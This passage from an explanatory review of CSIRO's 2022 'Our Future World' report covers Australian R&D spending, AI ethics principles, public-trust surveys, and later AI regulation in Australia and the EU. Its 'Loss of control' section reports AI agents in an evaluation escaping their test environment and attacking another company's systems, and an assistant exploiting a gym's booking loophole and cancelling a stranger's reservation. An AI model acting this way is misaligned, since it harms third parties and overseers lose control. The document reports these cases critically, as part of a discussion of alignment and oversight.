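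CSIRO was also worried more broadly about R&D intensity, which is R&D spending as a share of GDP. Between 2000 and 2019, it rose from 2.1% to 2.5% across the OECD and from 2.1% to 4.6% in South Korea. In Australia it fell from 2.1% in 2011–12 to 1.8% in 2019–20. Australian organisations spent a total of $35.6 billion on R&D in 2019–20, while Amazon alone spent $62.3 billion in 2020.

The decline continued after the report's figures end. Australia spent 1.66% of GDP on R&D in 2021–22 and 1.69% in 2023–24, against an OECD average of 2.7%, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *National productivity won't be boosted with flatlining business investment in R&D*. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Research and Experimental Development, Businesses, Australia* shows that business R&D has held steady at 0.9% of GDP since 2017–18, so the recent fall seems to have come mostly from governments,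 universities and non-profit bodies. This fits the warning in CSIRO's chapter that losing international students and their fees could leave universities with less to spend on research.

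## What does the report say about AI's risks, ethics and governance?

The last of the ten entries on AI is a single paragraph headed "The ethics of artificial intelligence". In the first half CSIRO lists what governments had done by 2022, and in the second half it argues that AI needs the public's acceptance. It refers to "emerging ethical issues" but doesn't name any. It doesn't mention, for example, that recruitment software may discriminate against women if it learns from past hiring decisions.

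### Eight voluntary principles

The Australian Government published its AI ethics principles in November 2019. There are eight:

- Human, social and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
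- Privacy protection and security: they should respect privacy and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should work reliably and in line with their intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI is significantly affecting them.
- Contestability: people should have a timely way to challenge what an AI system does to them.
- Accountability: the people responsible for a system should answer for its results, and humans should be able to oversee it.

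Hajkowicz and Emma Schleiger, two of the 2022 report's authors, also co-wrote the April 2019 CSIRO discussion paper that proposed a first version of these principles.

CSIRO writes that the government released the principles "to ensure AI is safe, secure and reliable", but they can't ensure this because they are voluntary. A company can ignore all eight without breaking the law, unless its conduct is illegal for another reason, such as discrimination.

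The paragraph also mentions "over 80 global responses" to ethical issues in AI. The number comes from a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who found 84 sets of guidelines. Most endorsed broad ideas such as transparency and fairness, but they differed a good deal on what those ideas meant and how to apply them. So the count is better evidence that organisations were worried about AI than that they agreed on what to do.

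The third development was the European Union's proposed AI law, which CSIRO describes as the "most stringent and advanced" in the world. CSIRO mentions only the law's ban on systems that pose an unacceptable risk to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. The ban was a small part of the proposal, and most of the new duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Companies could still sell these systems if they met requirements on testing, records and human oversight. Australia later considered similar rules.

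### Would assurance win people over?

CSIRO argues that AI can reach its full potential only if the public accepts it. It reports that 68% of Australians do not trust AI systems, but that 72–81% would be willing to use one if "assurance mechanisms" were in place, such as an independent ethics review or a code of conduct.

The percentages come from a 2021 study by Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and Caitlin Curtis of the University of Queensland. Working with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, they surveyed more than 6,000 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and Britain. KPMG sells assurance services, so it could benefit from a finding that people want more assurance, though that doesn't make the answers wrong.

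"Do not trust" overstates what many respondents said, because the 68% includes people who gave a neutral answer. The figure shows that 32% were willing to trust AI. The University of Queensland's news release about the study, *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), counts neutral answers in the same way. It gives a figure of 72% for all five countries and describes Australians as "leading the pack", which is hard to reconcile with a lower figure for Australia. The 68% and 72% figures may come from different questions.

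The survey gives CSIRO's argument some support. If 68% of Australians did not say they trusted AI and at least 72% would use it with a given kind of assurance, then at least 40% (68 + 72 − 100) would use it with that assurance despite not having said they trusted it.

CSIRO doesn't report how many people would have used AI without any assurance. A code of conduct might raise use by 22 percentage points or more if half the population would have used AI anyway, but by almost nothing if three quarters would have. Survey respondents can also easily say that an ethics review would change their minds, whereas real customers may have to pay more for the reviewed product or find out that the review exists.

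A later and much larger survey in the same series, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), found that 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI, and that 83% would be more willing to trust it with assurances such as international standards and monitoring for accuracy. That 83% could include people who would only move from very unwilling to slightly unwilling. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Stockhead's *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries*. The University of Queensland's *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (2023) summarises an edition in between, which put trust at 40% but asked about AI at work, so the three figures don't form a trend.

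By the 2025 survey, half of Australians were using AI regularly. Trust had hardly moved since the 2021 study, and only 30% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Gillespie and colleagues also found that 90% were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in Australia, so safeguards can't be the reason most users started using it. AI use has continued to spread since then. Roy Morgan's *AI usage shows an even gender split*, from July 2026, counts 13.5 million Australian users.

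Australians have become more wary of AI even as it has become more familiar. In polls by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, the share who said AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 65% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

So CSIRO was wrong if it meant that people wouldn't use AI until they trusted it, but it may still be right that trust will affect how much they use it and for what. The Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), which reports on research in partnership with Google, lists worries about personal data as one barrier to use. Lagonsin's *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (May 2026) reports on a Tech Policy Design Institute survey of more than 2,300 people, in which 70% said they would use AI more under strong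 rules. This is the most recent survey on a question close to CSIRO's, and it has the same weakness, because it records what people think they would do.

Trust probably matters more when AI acts on a person's behalf. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) describes an October poll of 1,442 adults by the research firm Conjointly. Only 26% would consider using a personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and 51% would not. Half would not let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking with them first. The most widely accepted unsupervised task was adding items to a shopping list, which only 25% would allow.

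Treating low trust as the main obstacle also overlooks people who trust AI too much. Among Australian employees who use AI at work, Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. A better aim for ethics policy would be AI systems that deserve trust and a way for users to identify them.

### The risks in other chapters

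CSIRO makes its other remarks on AI's dangers in three chapters. The "Increasingly autonomous" chapter mentions deepfakes as a malicious use of the generative models that also produce synthetic data for research.

In "Geopolitical shifts", CSIRO lists AI and advanced autonomous systems alongside precision missiles and cyber warfare as technologies that are changing defence, and notes that armed forces already use them. It focuses on which countries will have these systems, which older equipment they will make less useful, and how to defend against them. It doesn't discuss whether a weapon should be able to choose and attack a target without a person's approval, which is the main dispute about autonomous weapons.

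The same chapter has an entry on cyberattacks. Reports of cybercrime to the Australian Cyber Security Centre rose by 13% in 2020–21, to one every eight minutes. CSIRO puts the annual cost to the economy at $29 billion, a figure it supports partly with a 2018 press release from Microsoft, which sells security software. The entry doesn't mention AI, either as a tool for attackers or as a defence.

In "Unlocking the human dimension", CSIRO cites evidence that social media and algorithms that filter what people see can increase polarisation and create "echo chambers". The report doesn't call these algorithms AI, although systems that choose posts and videos were probably the AI that most Australians encountered most often in 2022.

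Splitting the subject up like this makes sense in a report on seven megatrends, but it makes the AI chapter less helpful to a manager who turns to it for planning. The chapter describes four useful applications in detail and mentions one specific misuse, deepfakes, in half a sentence.

### Loss of control

The report does not discuss AI systems that act against their users' intentions, or the possibility that people might lose control of them, which is a strange omission in a chapter called "Increasingly autonomous". Two of the eight government principles it cites are relevant: reliability, which requires a system to keep to its intended purpose, and accountability, which includes human oversight. However, the report does not list the principles.

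CSIRO has since taken a very different position. In its article *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (August 2026), research director Liming Zhu described AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people actually want, as "both real and urgent". The article gives several recent cases. In one, an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents had to solve a set of test problems. They broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, worked out that another company might have the solutions, and attacked its systems. In Zhu's account, the agents gained access and resources because these helped them finish the test, not because they desired power as such.

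Zhu gives the everyday example of an Australian who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the gym's software did not enforce the booking limits, so it booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked it to move them up a waiting list, it cancelled somebody else's reservation.

The kinds of assurance CSIRO recommended in 2022 may not have prevented this. An ethics board can review a developer's aims and procedures, but the assistant found its loophole while doing a routine job for an ordinary customer. Zhu argues that extra rules help only up to a point, because nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. Safety should therefore not depend on making one AI perfectly trustworthy. Zhu suggests a separate system could supervise the first, and asks whether it should be controlled by the AI's maker or by the organisation or country that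 uses the AI.

It would be unfair to expect "Our Future World" to have predicted these incidents, but the basic concern was decades old by 2022. Zhu traces it to a paper from 1960, and AI researchers had already collected many small examples of systems that did what an instruction literally said but defeated its purpose.

### Jobs

The report also leaves out jobs that AI might eliminate. Its main figure on labour is instead that Australia would need about 6.5 million more "digital workers" by 2025, a 79% increase from 2020. The figure comes from a study that Amazon Web Services commissioned from the consultancy AlphaBeta. Amazon Web Services sells cloud computing and benefits when more people know how to use it.

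The forecast of 6.5 million more digital workers by 2025 also doesn't show whether employers would need more people or fewer. If 6.5 million is a 79% increase, there were about 8.2 million digital workers in 2020 and there would be about 14.7 million in 2025, which is roughly the number of people in Australia who had any job that year. CSIRO's other figures from the study give the same total, since 103 million courses of training, at seven new skills per worker, comes to 14.7 million workers. A "digital worker" here is more or less anybody with a job, so the forecast was effectively that nearly everyone would need new digital skills, which is plausible.

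When the report came out, Hajkowicz said that digital skills would become more valuable and that AI would help people do their work better "rather than replacing human intelligence", according to Information Age, a magazine for computing professionals. He was extending the report's prediction about scientists to everyone else, again without a date or any conditions. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported by Xinhua, 76% of Australians thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. They may be wrong, but a report on the next 20 years should at least have covered the possibility of job losses.

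In CSIRO's defence, *Our Future World* is a short survey of seven large subjects, and CSIRO finished it before ChatGPT existed. CSIRO had also covered employment in an earlier study, *Tomorrow's Digitally Enabled Workforce*, which looked at how digital disruption might change Australian jobs over 20 years. The federal employment department helped fund that study, and the 2022 report cites it as an example of CSIRO's past work.

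This is a good reason to be brief, but a weaker reason for the AI chapter to leave out jobs and human control. The chapter gives the research budgets of three Australian software companies, which take up more space than a sentence on each of those topics would have.

### Australia kept its rules voluntary

In June 2023, about a year after the report, the Australian Government began consulting on whether AI needed new laws. In September 2024 it published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", including testing, record-keeping, human oversight and telling people when they are dealing with AI. At the same time, it proposed making a nearly identical list compulsory in high-risk settings. A Senate committee on AI adoption went further that November, recommending a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the whole economy.

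In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws and voluntary guidance for businesses. It also funded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise regulators, but the institute has no power to make rules.

In January 2026, only 9% of Australians had heard of the institute, according to the *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) by the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation that is campaigning for safer AI. A balanced approach was the most popular choice when respondents had that option, but 69% chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones.

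In May 2026 Australians were still debating whether existing laws were enough or AI needed its own legislation, eCommerceNews Australia reported. Voluntary guidance remained the country's main instrument specifically for AI, although more detailed guidance had by then been added to the 2019 principles. But general privacy, consumer and discrimination laws apply to AI, and in 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

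The European Union's law, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024, and its first bans, on practices such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. CSIRO's phrase "blanket ban" turned out to be too strong, since the Act prohibits a specific list of practices and lets police use live facial recognition in some circumstances. An amendment in July 2026 banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from 2 December 2026.

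The same amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Both dates are more than six years after the proposal that CSIRO described.
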